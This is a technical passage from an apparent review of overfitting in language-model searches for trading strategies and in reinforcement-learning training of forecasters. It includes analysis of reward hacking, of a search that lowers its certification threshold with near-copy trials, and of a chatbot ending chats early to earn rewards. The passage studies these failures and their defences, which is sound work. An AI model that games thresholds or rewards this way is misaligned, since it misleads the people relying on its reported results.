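The threshold depends on σ, which is estimated from the trials and reflects both luck and real differences in quality. Including many terrible strategies in a search therefore increases σ and raises the threshold for the best one.

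### The probability of backtest overfitting

Another method, from Bailey and colleagues, tests whether winning on part of the data predicts success on the rest. It works as follows:

1. Cut the selection period into equal blocks. Gençay uses 16.
2. Choose half the blocks and find the candidate that does best on them. With 16 blocks there are 12,870 ways to choose.
3. Rank that winner against all the other candidates on the remaining blocks, as a fraction ω between 0 (worst) and 1 (best).
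4. Repeat for every possible choice. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of choices in which ω is at most one half.

Suppose three rules make these profits in four blocks:

| Rule | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | −3 | −3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | −3 | −3 | 4 | 4 |

There are six ways to choose two of the four blocks. Rule A wins on blocks 1 and 2 but is the worst rule on blocks 3 and 4. Rule C wins on blocks 3 and 4 but is the worst on blocks 1 and 2. In the other four cases, rule B wins on both halves. The probability of backtest overfitting is therefore 2/6, or 33%. If all the candidates were pure noise, it would be about 50% on average.

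The measure depends on how the winner ranks against the other candidates, so a low value doesn't establish that a strategy makes money. In Gençay's search with 102 trials, the measure was 1%, yet the winner's Sharpe ratio fell from 1.69 to 0.18 on data from 2022 to 2025. The winner had stayed ahead of the other candidates, but most of them lost money. In a smaller search on exchange-traded funds, the measure was 80% and the winner's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.37 to −0.23. A high value is a useful warning that needs no new data.

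### When each candidate depends on earlier scores

Both methods are easiest to justify when someone writes the list of candidates before seeing any scores. A language model that reads each score before proposing the next candidate can overfit a holdout set much more than you would expect from the number of trials.

If 400 predictors guess at random on a holdout set of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the best of them should get about 54.7% right. A searcher who sees every exact score can reverse the answers of each predictor that scored below 50%, then let all 400 vote. Each predictor now agrees with the holdout answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small chance advantages. It gets about 69% of the holdout questions right, but only 50% of new ones. The vote is only the 401st trial, yet its holdout score is about nine standard errors above what the expected-maximum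 formula predicts.

*MadEvolve* (Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that dependence between candidates usually makes a correction too strict, since identical candidates have only one chance between them to score well by luck. This is true of near-copies, but not of candidates assembled from what earlier scores revealed, as in the voting example.

### Limiting what a search learns from the holdout set

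One remedy is to limit what the searcher learns about the holdout set. In the reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues (2015), a program keeps the holdout set and compares each candidate's score on it with the candidate's score on the training data. If the two are close, the program returns the training score, so the searcher learns almost nothing new about the holdout set. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised limit, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. After it has returned a fixed number of these noisy scores, it stops responding. In the voting example, the 400 predictors score about 50% on both sets, so the searcher mostly receives training scores. The combined vote is then fitted to the training data and not to the holdout set, so the overfitting shows up as a difference between its two scores.

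Blum and Hardt (2015) designed the Ladder algorithm for competition leaderboards. It publishes a new score only if the candidate beats the previous best by at least a fixed step, and it rounds that score to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best score.

Counting explains why this helps. With a step of 5 percentage points, the published best can rise at most 20 times between 0% and 100%. Over 1,000 submissions, there are about e⁹⁶ possible histories of feedback. Each history leads a given searcher to a particular next candidate, so the search can reach at most about e¹⁰³ candidates. For a holdout set of n questions, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's, applied to all the reachable candidates at once) limits the gap between holdout and true accuracy, with 95% probability, to

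√( ln(2 × reachable candidates / 0.05) / (2n) )

With 10,000 questions, that is 7 percentage points, compared with 2 points for 1,000 candidates fixed in advance. With exact scores, the number of possible histories is so large that the formula gives no useful guarantee. The Ladder therefore limits the harm from adaptive search, but it also hides real improvements smaller than the step.

In *Can a search hold its own bar?*, a later single-author preprint, Gençay (2026) gave a language model similar feedback while it searched for trading strategies. The feedback showed only whether a candidate had beaten the best Sharpe ratio so far by at least 0.10. Gençay ran three searches, which were too few to show whether this reduced overfitting.

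Some systems instead show the searcher the test results. *EVOQUANT* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to diagnose and edit existing trading strategies, and reports a higher test Sharpe ratio for all seven strategies tried. However, the prompt for the diagnosis includes the test Sharpe ratio, and the score for accepting an edit rewards improvement outside the training and validation data. The test gains therefore don't appear to be independent evidence. A comparison on one strategy fits this reading. The full system raised the test Sharpe ratio by 0.98, and random edits under the same acceptance procedure raised it by 0.65. Without that procedure, the gain was 0.13.

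The strictest rule is to use the holdout set only once. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, presents a system that sends at most three candidates from discovery to validation. The system records that it is about to open the final holdout set before doing so, so a crash after that point still counts as the one use. In its thirteenth run on one market, the language model proposed selling same-day options on a Nasdaq-100 fund on Mondays and Tuesdays when the price was high enough. This trading rule had a Sharpe ratio of 2.94 in discovery, 3.34 in validation and 0.26 on the holdout set. Validation contained only 43 trades, so the 3.34 was weaker evidence than it looked.

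### MadEvolve's case that its search does research

MadEvolve uses several commercial language models to rewrite a trading program. A simulator scores each version, and the system builds new versions from the best ones. Kvasiuk and colleagues applied it to Bitcoin, using one-minute prices. They fitted a price forecaster on data from 2022 and 2023, selected programs by their profit in 2024, and tested the winners on January to October 2025.

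The best strategy by Sharpe ratio came from a run of 743 candidates that changed both the forecaster's inputs and the trading rules. Its profit fell by 61%, from $1.85 million on the 2024 validation data to $724,000 on the 2025 test data. The test period was shorter, with 283 days against 366, so profit per day fell by about half. The starting strategy's total profit also fell, from $83,000 to $47,000. If the evolved strategy's profit had fallen by the same proportion, it would have made about $1.05 million on the test data, which is about $330,000 more than it did. This shortfall is a better guide to overfitting than the whole fall, although some of it could come from greater sensitivity to market conditions.

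A different run, which changed only how the program placed orders, made the most money, with a profit of $2.24 million in validation and $1.20 million in the test. It kept 54% of its validation profit, close to the starting strategy's 57%, so it shows little sign of overfitting.

Kvasiuk and colleagues offer three main arguments that the search found a real improvement. First, all four runs that optimised profit also improved on the starting strategy in the test data. Second, in the 743-candidate run, the leading program's test profit generally rose as the search continued, whereas it should have stayed flat if the gains were pure luck. Third, the validation profit was far above what they would expect from repeatedly trying the starting strategy. They put the standard deviation of the starting strategy's yearly profit at $17,200, so the best of 335 draws would make about $141,000. The actual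 profit was 103 standard deviations above the starting strategy's.

The first argument is the strongest, because the search program had no access to the test results. But the test data may have influenced the design of the search. Its designers limited the number of adjustable values in each program after pilot runs did badly out of sample, and those pilots may have used the same 2025 data.

The figure of 103 standard deviations is misleading because the evolved strategy traded almost 15 times as much as the starting one. Larger trades raise both profit and its random variation, but the calculation keeps the variation at its original size. If the starting strategy was already profitable, increasing trade size would also raise test profit during the search. The team checked for this separately and found that, on test data, the four evolved strategies made between 1.2 and 2.9 times what the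 starting strategy would have made at the same volume under their model of trading costs.

The Sharpe ratio allows a fairer comparison, because it doesn't change when every trade grows in proportion. An annual Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of about 1. If 743 independent candidates all had a true Sharpe ratio of 4.81, the starting strategy's validation figure, the best measured ratio would be expected to reach about 8.0 by luck. The evolved strategy reached 8.85, which is only slightly higher. This rough calculation probably understates the evidence for a real improvement, because the candidates shared many trades and luck would therefore raise the best score by less. Even so, most of that evidence has to come from the test data, where the Sharpe ratio rose from 3.82 to 5.65.

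### Why Gençay rejected every strategy

In Gençay's harder task, GPT-4.1 agents had to build strategies from a fixed list of price and volume features, and 99 of their 100 proposals were valid. The best one traded against recent price moves, taking volume into account, and changed its positions monthly. On the held-out data it returned 4.7% over four years, compared with 40.8% from holding all the stocks.

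| | Kvasiuk and colleagues, 743-candidate run | Gençay, 102-trial search |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Bitcoin, every minute | 453 large US stocks, every day |
| Starting point | A strategy already profitable in the simulator | No established strategy |
| Period for selection | 2024 | 2017–2021 |
| Held-out period | January to October 2025 | 2022–2025 |
| Trading costs | Fee of 0.015% and market impact; orders that the price reaches fill completely | Commission of 0.01%, spread of 0.02%, market impact and the cost of borrowing shares |
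| Test for luck | Profit against random variation around the starting strategy | Deflated Sharpe ratio, probability of backtest overfitting and a confidence interval on held-out data |
| Sharpe ratio, selection period | 8.85 | 1.69 |
| Sharpe ratio, held-out period | 5.65 | 0.18 |
| Comparison on held-out data | 3.82 (starting strategy) | 0.60 (holding all the stocks) |

Search size doesn't explain the disagreement. Going from 102 to 743 trials raises K by only about 25%, and the larger search produced the favourable result.

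The main difference is that Kvasiuk and colleagues asked whether a search can improve a program that already makes money in their simulator, while Gençay asked whether a search can find a profitable strategy in a heavily studied market. Order placement also gives a search clearer feedback than forecasting does, because a small change affects thousands of trades. When the MadEvolve team changed only the forecaster, validation profit rose to $207,000, but test profit fell from the starting strategy's $47,000 to $28,000.

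The simulator matters just as much. A simple forecaster with three inputs had a Sharpe ratio of 4.81 in the simulator before any search, which suggests that profits are too easy to make there. The simulator's prices combine several exchanges, so a recorded low may come from an exchange where the order was not waiting, but the simulator still fills the whole order at the chosen price. Kvasiuk and colleagues suspect that the combined data contains artificial patterns, and say that the results don't transfer directly to live trading. A search that exploits such patterns is hacking its reward, and its profit survives in test data from the same simulator because that data contains the same patterns.

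Gençay's rejection of a strategy also doesn't show that it is worthless, because he certifies a strategy only if the confidence interval for its held-out Sharpe ratio excludes zero. For the best GPT-4.1 strategy, the interval ran from −0.80 to 1.14, which is compatible with either a useful or a worthless strategy. In five shorter repetitions, the chosen strategies all made between 26% and 33% on held-out data, but all failed the deflated Sharpe test. The outcome was clearer in a second search with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, where the winner's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.44 to −0.33. Two passive portfolios of exchange-traded funds did pass his tests over a nine-year period, but four years of daily data were too few to confirm a moderate advantage.

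The two sets of results are compatible. MadEvolve's gains are too consistent across dates to be only selection luck, but they may depend on the simulator. The evidence doesn't show that Gençay's strategies are worthless, but it doesn't justify paying to trade them either.

### Future data passes every correction

Gençay also planted a strategy that used the next day's return, which no trader could know. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the selection period and 51.5 in the held-out period, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00. He says it also passed the test for backtest overfitting, though he gives no figure. It would pass because a strategy that uses the next day's return will rank first on any choice of blocks.

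Increasing the number of trials would not help, because even ten thousand trials with a standard deviation of 0.5 would put the threshold at only 1.93. The correction estimates the contribution of luck, which accounted for almost none of this profit.

A Sharpe ratio of 35 is obviously suspicious, but a weaker leak could produce a believable 2 or 3 that also passes the correction for the number of trials. Temporal leakage therefore has to be controlled separately. GPT-4.1 had no access to future prices through its tools and still found a strategy with a misleading Sharpe ratio of 1.69, so the correction is still needed when leakage is controlled.

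Gençay prevents this kind of leak by restricting the model to approved features and delaying every trade until the day after its signal. These measures don't remove information about past markets that the model learned in training. That information would tend to help his strategies, so it can't explain why they failed.

### How mediocre trials lower the threshold

In his later preprint, Gençay moved the correction into the search. The program updates the threshold after each trial and accepts a candidate only if its Sharpe ratio is above σ × K(N). He shows that a search can then lower the threshold by adding mediocre candidates, which he calls variance dilution.

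Suppose there are N trials with variance V, and the next one scores exactly their average. The sum of squared deviations stays the same, but the variance now divides it by N instead of N − 1. The new variance is V × (N − 1)/N, so σ changes by a fraction of about −1/(2N). The count factor K rises, but slowly. It grows roughly like √(2 ln N), and differentiating this gives a relative increase of 1/(2N ln N). Adding the two changes gives

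relative change in the threshold ≈ −(1/(2N)) × (1 − 1/ln N)

This is negative whenever N is above e, so in practice from the third trial onwards.

With 100 trials, σ falls by 0.50% and K rises by about 0.11%, so the threshold falls by about 0.39%. One such trial barely matters, but the effect accumulates. If σ starts at 0.5, the full formula gives these thresholds:

| Average trials added to the first 100 | σ | K(N) | Threshold |
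|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.53 | 1.27 |
| 50 | 0.41 | 2.67 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 2.77 | 0.98 |

A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.15 fails after the first 100 trials but passes after 50 more that score exactly the average, even though there is no new evidence about the strategy. At N = 100, adding a trial that scores within about 0.9 standard deviations of the average lowers the threshold. In an honest search, more extreme scores offset this effect, but a search that produces only slight variations of an average strategy has no such scores to offset it.

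Gençay proposes two defences. The first is a variance floor, a minimum for V set before the search starts. He used 0.120, taken from earlier searches, which would stop the threshold from falling below about 0.96 in the example above. The floor limits the fall, but the threshold can still drop a long way when the initial variance is high. The second defence is never to let the threshold fall, so in the example it would stay at 1.27. Mediocre trials then can't lower the threshold, but Gençay acknowledges that this defence isn't absolute. Extreme scores raise the threshold permanently, so once a search has a promising candidate, there is still a mild incentive to add filler trials instead of bold experiments.

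Gençay uses the full count of trials in the threshold, although counting only independent trials may seem fairer because near-copies add fewer chances of a lucky score. In his searches, about 100 trials amounted to only 6 to 8 independent series of returns by one measure. Using that smaller number inside the search would make manipulation easier, because near-copies would then lower both σ and K, so he reports it afterwards. Zhang's system rejects near-copies before scoring them, which blocks the simplest form of dilution.

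### What happened in 53 searches

Gençay ran 53 searches, most with a budget of 100 candidates, using GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 on US stocks and exchange-traded funds. He fixed the main plan before the first run. The program applied the threshold in 37 searches but not in the other 16.

All 16 searches without a threshold reported a strategy. Of the 37 searches with a threshold, 36 reported that no strategy could be certified. The other accepted a strategy with a held-out Sharpe ratio of 0.58 and an interval from −0.29 to 1.54. The interval included zero for every strategy selected in the study. The threshold therefore changed what the program reported, but there is no sign that it led the models to better strategies.

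Gençay didn't plant any good strategies, so the study can't show how many the threshold would reject. The intervals typically extended about 0.9 on either side of the estimate, so they could confirm only a large advantage.

He tested dilution separately by inserting 30 near-average trials into 12 recorded searches. The threshold fell by a median of 0.18 without a defence and 0.05 with the variance floor, and it never fell under the rule against lowering it. After the insertion, a new strategy passed the threshold in four of the 12 searches without a defence, and in one under each defence.

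It is less clear whether language models exploit this without prompting. When GPT-4.1 was shown the threshold and the threshold could fall, 69% of its candidates were near-copies of earlier ones, compared with 65% when it was shown only the ordinary results and 64% with a threshold that could not fall. Each figure is the median of three searches, so the differences may be due to chance. The models were also not trained on the outcome. Training that rewarded accepted strategies would create a much stronger incentive to produce near-copies.

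A simple rule stopped the program once the threshold had stayed at or above the best score for three trials in a row. With this rule, the searches ended after 8 or 9 trials and cost about $0.10 instead of $1.80. Like nearly all the full searches, they reported nothing certifiable.

### What counts as a trial

All these corrections need an accurate count of trials, and the number in a program's log is often too low. Kvasiuk and colleagues also ran a 200-round search with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which raised test profit from $47,000 to $340,000. Another run of the same length, with a slightly different prompt, raised it by only 44%. Anyone who picks the better run to report is choosing from 400 rounds of search, but that run's log records only 200.

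A developer should count abandoned runs, earlier prompts, simulator changes and variants a colleague tried by hand, as long as someone scored them on the same data. If nobody recorded them, no formula can recover the number. It is then safer to settle on one candidate and test it on data that played no part in any of those choices.

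## Training a forecaster on questions already resolved

A forecaster trained on past questions with known outcomes can easily overfit the reward, even if no later information reaches it. Each outcome is only a yes or a no, so it is weak evidence of whether a forecast of 70% was good.

### The Brier score as a reward

The usual reward is the negative of the Brier score, (p − y)², the same squared-error loss that Zhang and Stadie used to measure leakage. Here p is the forecast and y is the outcome, 1 or 0. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Let q be the event's true chance, meaning the best probability anyone could have given with the information available at the time. The expected penalty is then

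q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecast affects only the first term, which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. An honest forecast therefore does better on average than any other. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper.

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the expected penalty is 0.21 for an honest forecast of 70% and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%. In the 70% of cases where the event happens, however, the forecast of 100% gets no penalty and the honest one gets 0.09. The honest forecast has a lower average penalty only because, when the event does not happen, it gets 0.49 and the forecast of 100% gets 1.00.

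This average emerges only over many questions. The honest forecast's advantage over a forecast of 100% reaches twice its standard error after about 37 independent questions like this one. Its advantage over a forecast of 80% is only 0.01 per question and takes about 340 questions to reach the same threshold.

Outcomes are also weak evidence about the quality of reasoning. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) checked 150 attempts by advanced models at 30 live questions. Forecasts with reasoning errors were correct about as often as those without. Thirty questions are too few to rule out a moderate difference, but a reward based on these outcomes would have reinforced many of the flawed forecasts.

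### Repeated passes and shared events

Training repeatedly on the same questions can make the noise more harmful, because each question keeps the same lucky or unlucky outcome. Suppose a thousand questions each have a true chance of 70%. On the first pass, the model can do no better than answer 70%. After many passes, it may recognise each question and answer 100% for the 700 or so events that happened and 0% for the rest, which brings its training penalty to zero. If it then answers new questions of the same kind with 100% and 0% in the same proportions, it will be wrong 42% of the time, and its average Brier score will be 0.42, twice what it would get by always answering 70%.

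Questions that depend on one event share their luck. A dataset might ask who will win an election, which party will carry each state and how share prices will react. If m questions have a correlation of ρ between every pair of outcomes, they provide as much information about the average outcome as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent questions

One hundred questions with a pairwise correlation of 0.2 provide about as much information as 5 independent questions. If many of them depend on the same contest and the favourite loses, training may penalise the model dozens of times for a single surprise, and the model may learn to underestimate favourites in general. In a test set, the same correlation makes results look more precise than they are.

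Related questions can still be useful if the model sees different information each time. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 1,028 events and asked about most of them on several dates, which gave 3,965 forecasting tasks. This produced a better Brier score on later events than asking about each event once (0.626 against 0.668, where lower is better). These scores add up the squared errors for every possible answer, which doubles the score of a yes-or-no question. The paper calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole events, so forecasts that shared an outcome did not count as independent evidence.

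### How a common training step causes overconfidence

GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that most of these teams use, has the model write a group of forecasts for each question. It then converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes forecasts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps updates similar in size across questions, but it also removes most of the extra penalty for being confidently wrong that makes the Brier score reward honesty.

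Suppose the true chance is 0.7 and a group contains two forecasts, 70% and 100%.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the 70% forecast | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for the 100% forecast | 0 | −1 | −0.30 |
| Advantage of the 100% forecast, group average subtracted | +0.045 | −0.255 | −0.045 |
| Advantage of the 100% forecast, also divided by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

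Training correctly moves the model away from 100% when only the average is subtracted. Adding the division moves it towards 100%, because training then depends only on how often a forecast wins.

In larger groups, Ye and colleagues show that the division makes training behave as if each outcome's chance were proportional to its true chance divided by the standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome occurs. If half the forecasts are 70% and half are 100%, the standard deviation is 0.045 when the event happens and 0.255 when it doesn't. Training then treats a true chance of 70% as if it were 93%.

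Bereket and Leskovec measured the effect in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) using calibration error, which groups forecasts by their stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the share of events that happened. On 10,000 simulated outcomes, the error was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the results of gene experiments, the errors were 0.292 and 0.036. Accuracy, which counts only whether the forecast was on the right side of 50%, was almost the same with and without the division (67% and 68%), so a team that monitored accuracy alone would have missed the problem. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern on real-world events, with both the Brier and the logarithmic score as rewards.

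### Ten thousand questions in time order

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. Polymarket users trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price serves as the crowd's probability. For each question, the team picked a random date before the market's scheduled close and gave the model news headlines from before that date. They trained the model on each question once, in chronological order. In a second experiment, they added about 100,000 questions generated by their company's software.

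With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. One model put the chance that President Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event at exactly zero. When GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme, but some answers became gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. The team therefore added penalties for nonsense, foreign-language passages and missing explanations. They also tried ReMax, which subtracts a learned baseline from the reward and does not divide by the standard deviation.

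The models were tested on 1,265 later questions. The trained models in this table learned from the larger training set, and the ReMax forecast combines seven answers to each question.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| ReMax, seven answers combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
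| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The improvement over the starting model is very unlikely to be luck (p < 0.001). The lead over o1, a much larger model, is less certain because it was significant at the 5% level for ReMax but not for GRPO, and because combining seven answers usually improves a forecast by itself. The market was far more accurate than any of the models.

In a simulation, each model bought one share per question, on whichever side it thought was too cheap, and paid one cent in costs. ReMax made $52 on stakes of $433, GRPO without the division made $54, and o1 made $39. If market prices were accurate and the questions independent, ReMax's total would have a standard deviation of about $14, so its $52 profit is hard to attribute to chance. Its $13 lead over o1 could more easily be luck, because the gap between them would have a standard deviation of about $12 if they took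 opposite sides on a fifth of the questions.

A model can be less accurate than the market overall and still profit where the market is wrong. Nearly all of ReMax's profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents. But even the untrained model made money, including when it had to bet on every question, which suggests that the simulation may have made profit too easy. The simulation used the last quoted price in any market with some trading, and a real trader might not have been able to buy at that price, so the profit is less well established than the forecasting gain.

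### Open-ended questions from the news

Half of all guesses on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions are right, so training often reinforces bad reasoning. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, reduced this problem with questions that have no list of answers, such as who will become Ukraine's prime minister by a given date. The model gives one answer and the probability p that it is right. The reward is

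1 + 2p − p² if the answer is right, and −p² if it is wrong

If the model states a confidence of p and its answer has a chance q of being right, the expected reward is q + 2pq − p². For a given q, this is highest when p equals q, so the model still does best by stating its confidence honestly.

Adding 1 to the reward for a right answer encourages the model to attempt hard questions. Without this bonus, an honest model's expected reward is q², where q is the chance that its answer is right. Replacing an answer that has a 5% chance with one that has a 10% chance then gains only 0.0075, compared with 0.0575 when the bonus is included. A model trained without the bonus answered "Unknown" to about 40% of questions, compared with about 4% for a model trained with it.

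Language models wrote the questions from about 248,000 news articles. Over 40% of the questions that passed the first checks contained the answer, despite instructions to avoid this. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the forecaster's predictions worse. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions gave better results than training on 30,000 with only the leaked answers removed. The final set contained 52,183 of the generated questions, with outcomes up to April 2025, and about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site.

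The test used 302 questions from May to August 2025, written from news outlets that did not appear in the training set. The trained 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 15 times its size, but GPT-OSS-120B was clearly better on 449 later Metaculus questions.

The recipe worked less well when Ye and colleagues applied it to GLM-4.5-Air, a larger model that searches for its own evidence. The Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on one set of later events but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on another, and the confidence intervals overlap in both cases. Ye and colleagues suggest that the recipe helped less because it trains the model on articles it did not retrieve itself. The model made fewer searches and read fewer articles after this training.

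### Is a lead of 0.002 real?

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for one pass over 2,113 Polymarket questions, letting it search the web during training. On 265 other questions, it scored 0.254 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 (lower is better). They present this as beating the frontier model at about 5% of the cost.

The paper gives no confidence interval for its 0.002 lead, but the standard error can be roughly estimated from Turtel and colleagues' results. With 1,265 questions, a difference of 0.011 was significant at the 5% level and one of 0.010 was not, which implies a standard error of about 0.005. With 265 questions, it would be roughly 0.01, five times the reported lead. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.002 more than 80% of the time. Confirming a lead this small would take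 over 20,000 independent questions.

Both models also did worse than answering 50% to every question, which would score 0.25. The market scored 0.189. Afifi and colleagues emphasise that the trained model's lead over Opus 4.5 grew to 0.007 on the 104 questions where the market was least certain, but the standard error is larger there too. Its leads over three other commercial models ranged from 0.019 to 0.032, about two to three standard errors, so at least the largest is probably real. Matching Opus 4.5 at a twentieth of the cost would be useful if either model had shown skill at the task.

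Training increased the share of questions on which the model submitted a forecast from 79% to nearly 100%. Calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, but this measure is noisy because it is computed from ten groups of about 26 questions each. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an error of about 0.07.

Afifi and colleagues say the model learns to forecast by learning to search. After training, it made 2.25 search attempts per question, down from 3.8, which they interpret as discipline. Ye and colleagues tested a similar claim directly by saving the articles their model found before and after training and giving both sets to several models. The articles found after training improved the Brier score by only 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06. Most of the gain therefore came from getting better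 at turning evidence into probabilities.

### Replacing outcomes with less noisy rewards

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis, tested how much random outcomes harm training. He took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage chance. He rewarded one model based on the correct number, a second based on a simulated yes or no drawn with that chance, and a third only for using the right format. After 512 problems, the first model gave the original answer about 75% of the time, the second about 65% and the third about 67.5%, so the random outcomes had taught the second model nothing useful.

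Levy had earlier trained models on real questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, with the outcomes as the reward, and the models ended up answering 50% to everything. He concluded that outcomes were too noisy for training at this scale and rewarded agreement with Polymarket prices instead. On this measure, small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had learned to predict the market's price from a news summary, but this does not show that they would forecast events better than the market, since the reward penalised any disagreement with the price.

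In an October 2026 note, Levy reported that eight of the 1,024 news summaries, including four from the main experiment, contained the market price or a figure close to it. He calculated that those four could change the gap between two models by at most 0.039, while the trained models led Claude by 0.2 to 0.3. But he averaged over all 512 questions, and the comparison used only the last 128. If all four leaks were among those 128, the limit would be 0.16, which is still smaller than the lead, and Claude had read the same summaries.

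The note also acknowledges that the outcome experiments used GRPO with the division by the standard deviation, which Levy believes weakens their results. The division could explain the failure on the mathematics problems, because it makes an answer of 100 more rewarding than a correct answer of 60. It is less likely to explain why models settled on 50%, since it usually pushes forecasts towards the extremes. These experiments do not show that outcomes are unusable as rewards, since the teams that left out the division and trained on more questions got clear improvements.

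Chai and colleagues train a forecaster on grades from a second language model, which assesses how well the forecaster searched, weighed evidence and justified its probability, without seeing the outcome. On 229 resolved questions, one version trained this way scored 0.151 (lower is better), down from 0.192 after the preceding stage of imitation training. On another 126 questions, the score improved from 0.162 to 0.147, a difference that could be due to chance. Using grades keeps luck in the outcomes out of the reward, but the forecaster may learn to write whatever the grader scores highly.

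### Which choices protected against overfitting

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation has the strongest support. It did better in controlled comparisons on simulated outcomes, gene experiments and world events. A comparison by Chandak and colleagues also directly supports filtering generated questions.

The evidence for using each question only once is mixed. Turtel and colleagues say that repeated passes cause severe overfitting because the model "learns the future", but they give no figures. Chandak and colleagues made five passes over their questions and still improved on later events. Bereket and Leskovec made 16 passes, and their forecasts for new genes were well calibrated once they had removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards. A single pass is a sensible default for a few thousand yes-or-no questions. Developers who make more passes can stop early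 if forecasts drift towards 0% or 100%, as *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) advises. Question order seems to matter less, since Chandak and colleagues saw no notable difference between time order and random order.

Only some of the gains come from a test that was later than all the training data.

| Study | Training questions | Test questions | Timing of the test |
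|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 10,000, then about 100,000 more | 1,265 | Forecast dates after the last training outcome |
| Chandak and colleagues | About 54,000 | 302 | Outcomes after the last training outcome |
| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 | 265 | Outcomes after the last training outcome |
| Levy, market prices | 512 | The last 128 of the 512 | No separation in time |
| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 events on several dates | 230 events | Events from the three months after the training period |

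Turtel and colleagues state their rule before describing the generated questions, and do not say separately that those questions had all resolved before the test. Chandak and colleagues kept their test questions unseen until the end, but they chose the reward using validation questions from July 2025, which was inside the test period. This could have favoured choices that happened to suit that summer's news.

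Afifi and colleagues' rule leaves a larger gap. Their forecast dates fall 7 to 90 days before the outcome, so a test question could ask for a forecast as of April about a meeting due by July. If a training question about the same negotiations resolved in June, the model has already learned something nobody knew in April. Requiring every test forecast date to come after the last training outcome prevents this.

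## Finding behaviour that raises the reward without improving the work

Testing a model on later events can reveal leakage and overfitting but still miss reward hacking. For example, if customers tend to leave a heart after a friendly goodbye, a bank's chatbot that says goodbye too early will keep earning hearts on next month's new questions. Developers therefore have to look for such behaviour directly.

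### Why almost every proxy can be hacked

Skalse and colleagues showed that a safe proxy must rank all policies as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is constant. The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means some policy together with every policy that differs from it by small changes in probability. A language model nearly meets this condition, because training can adjust the probability of its outputs by small amounts.

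The argument is short when policies can pick a plan at random and then follow it. If the proxy and the true reward never conflict, one policy is best by both and another is worst by both. A mixture follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. For any other policy, the mixture with some λ = α matches its proxy value, and the mixture with some λ = β matches its true value. If α and β differ, the mixture with λ halfway between them scores higher than the policy on one reward and lower on the other, which is a conflict. So α must equal β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

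In the cleaning robot example, a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe while the robot follows fixed plans, but not once it can mix them. Cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy value of 0, so α = 0, and a true value of 1 out of a possible 3, so β = 1/3. The mixture halfway between α and β cleans the whole house one day in six. Its average proxy value is 1/3 and its average true value is 0.5, so it scores higher than the kitchen plan on the proxy and lower on the true reward.

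The theorem still applies when only good policies are considered, because it also covers the set of policies within any fixed distance of the best proxy value. It covers the set of policies that are almost free of randomness too. For finite sets, the original paper stated that a safe and useful proxy exists whenever at least two policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition to require that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, do not all lie on one line. For example, with only two policies of different true value, a proxy can rank them correctly, rank them the wrong way round or tie them, and none of these is both safe and new.

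Almost any learned reward is hackable, so Skalse and colleagues recommend training on one in a controlled setting and validating the resulting policy before anyone uses it.

### More capable agents find more faults

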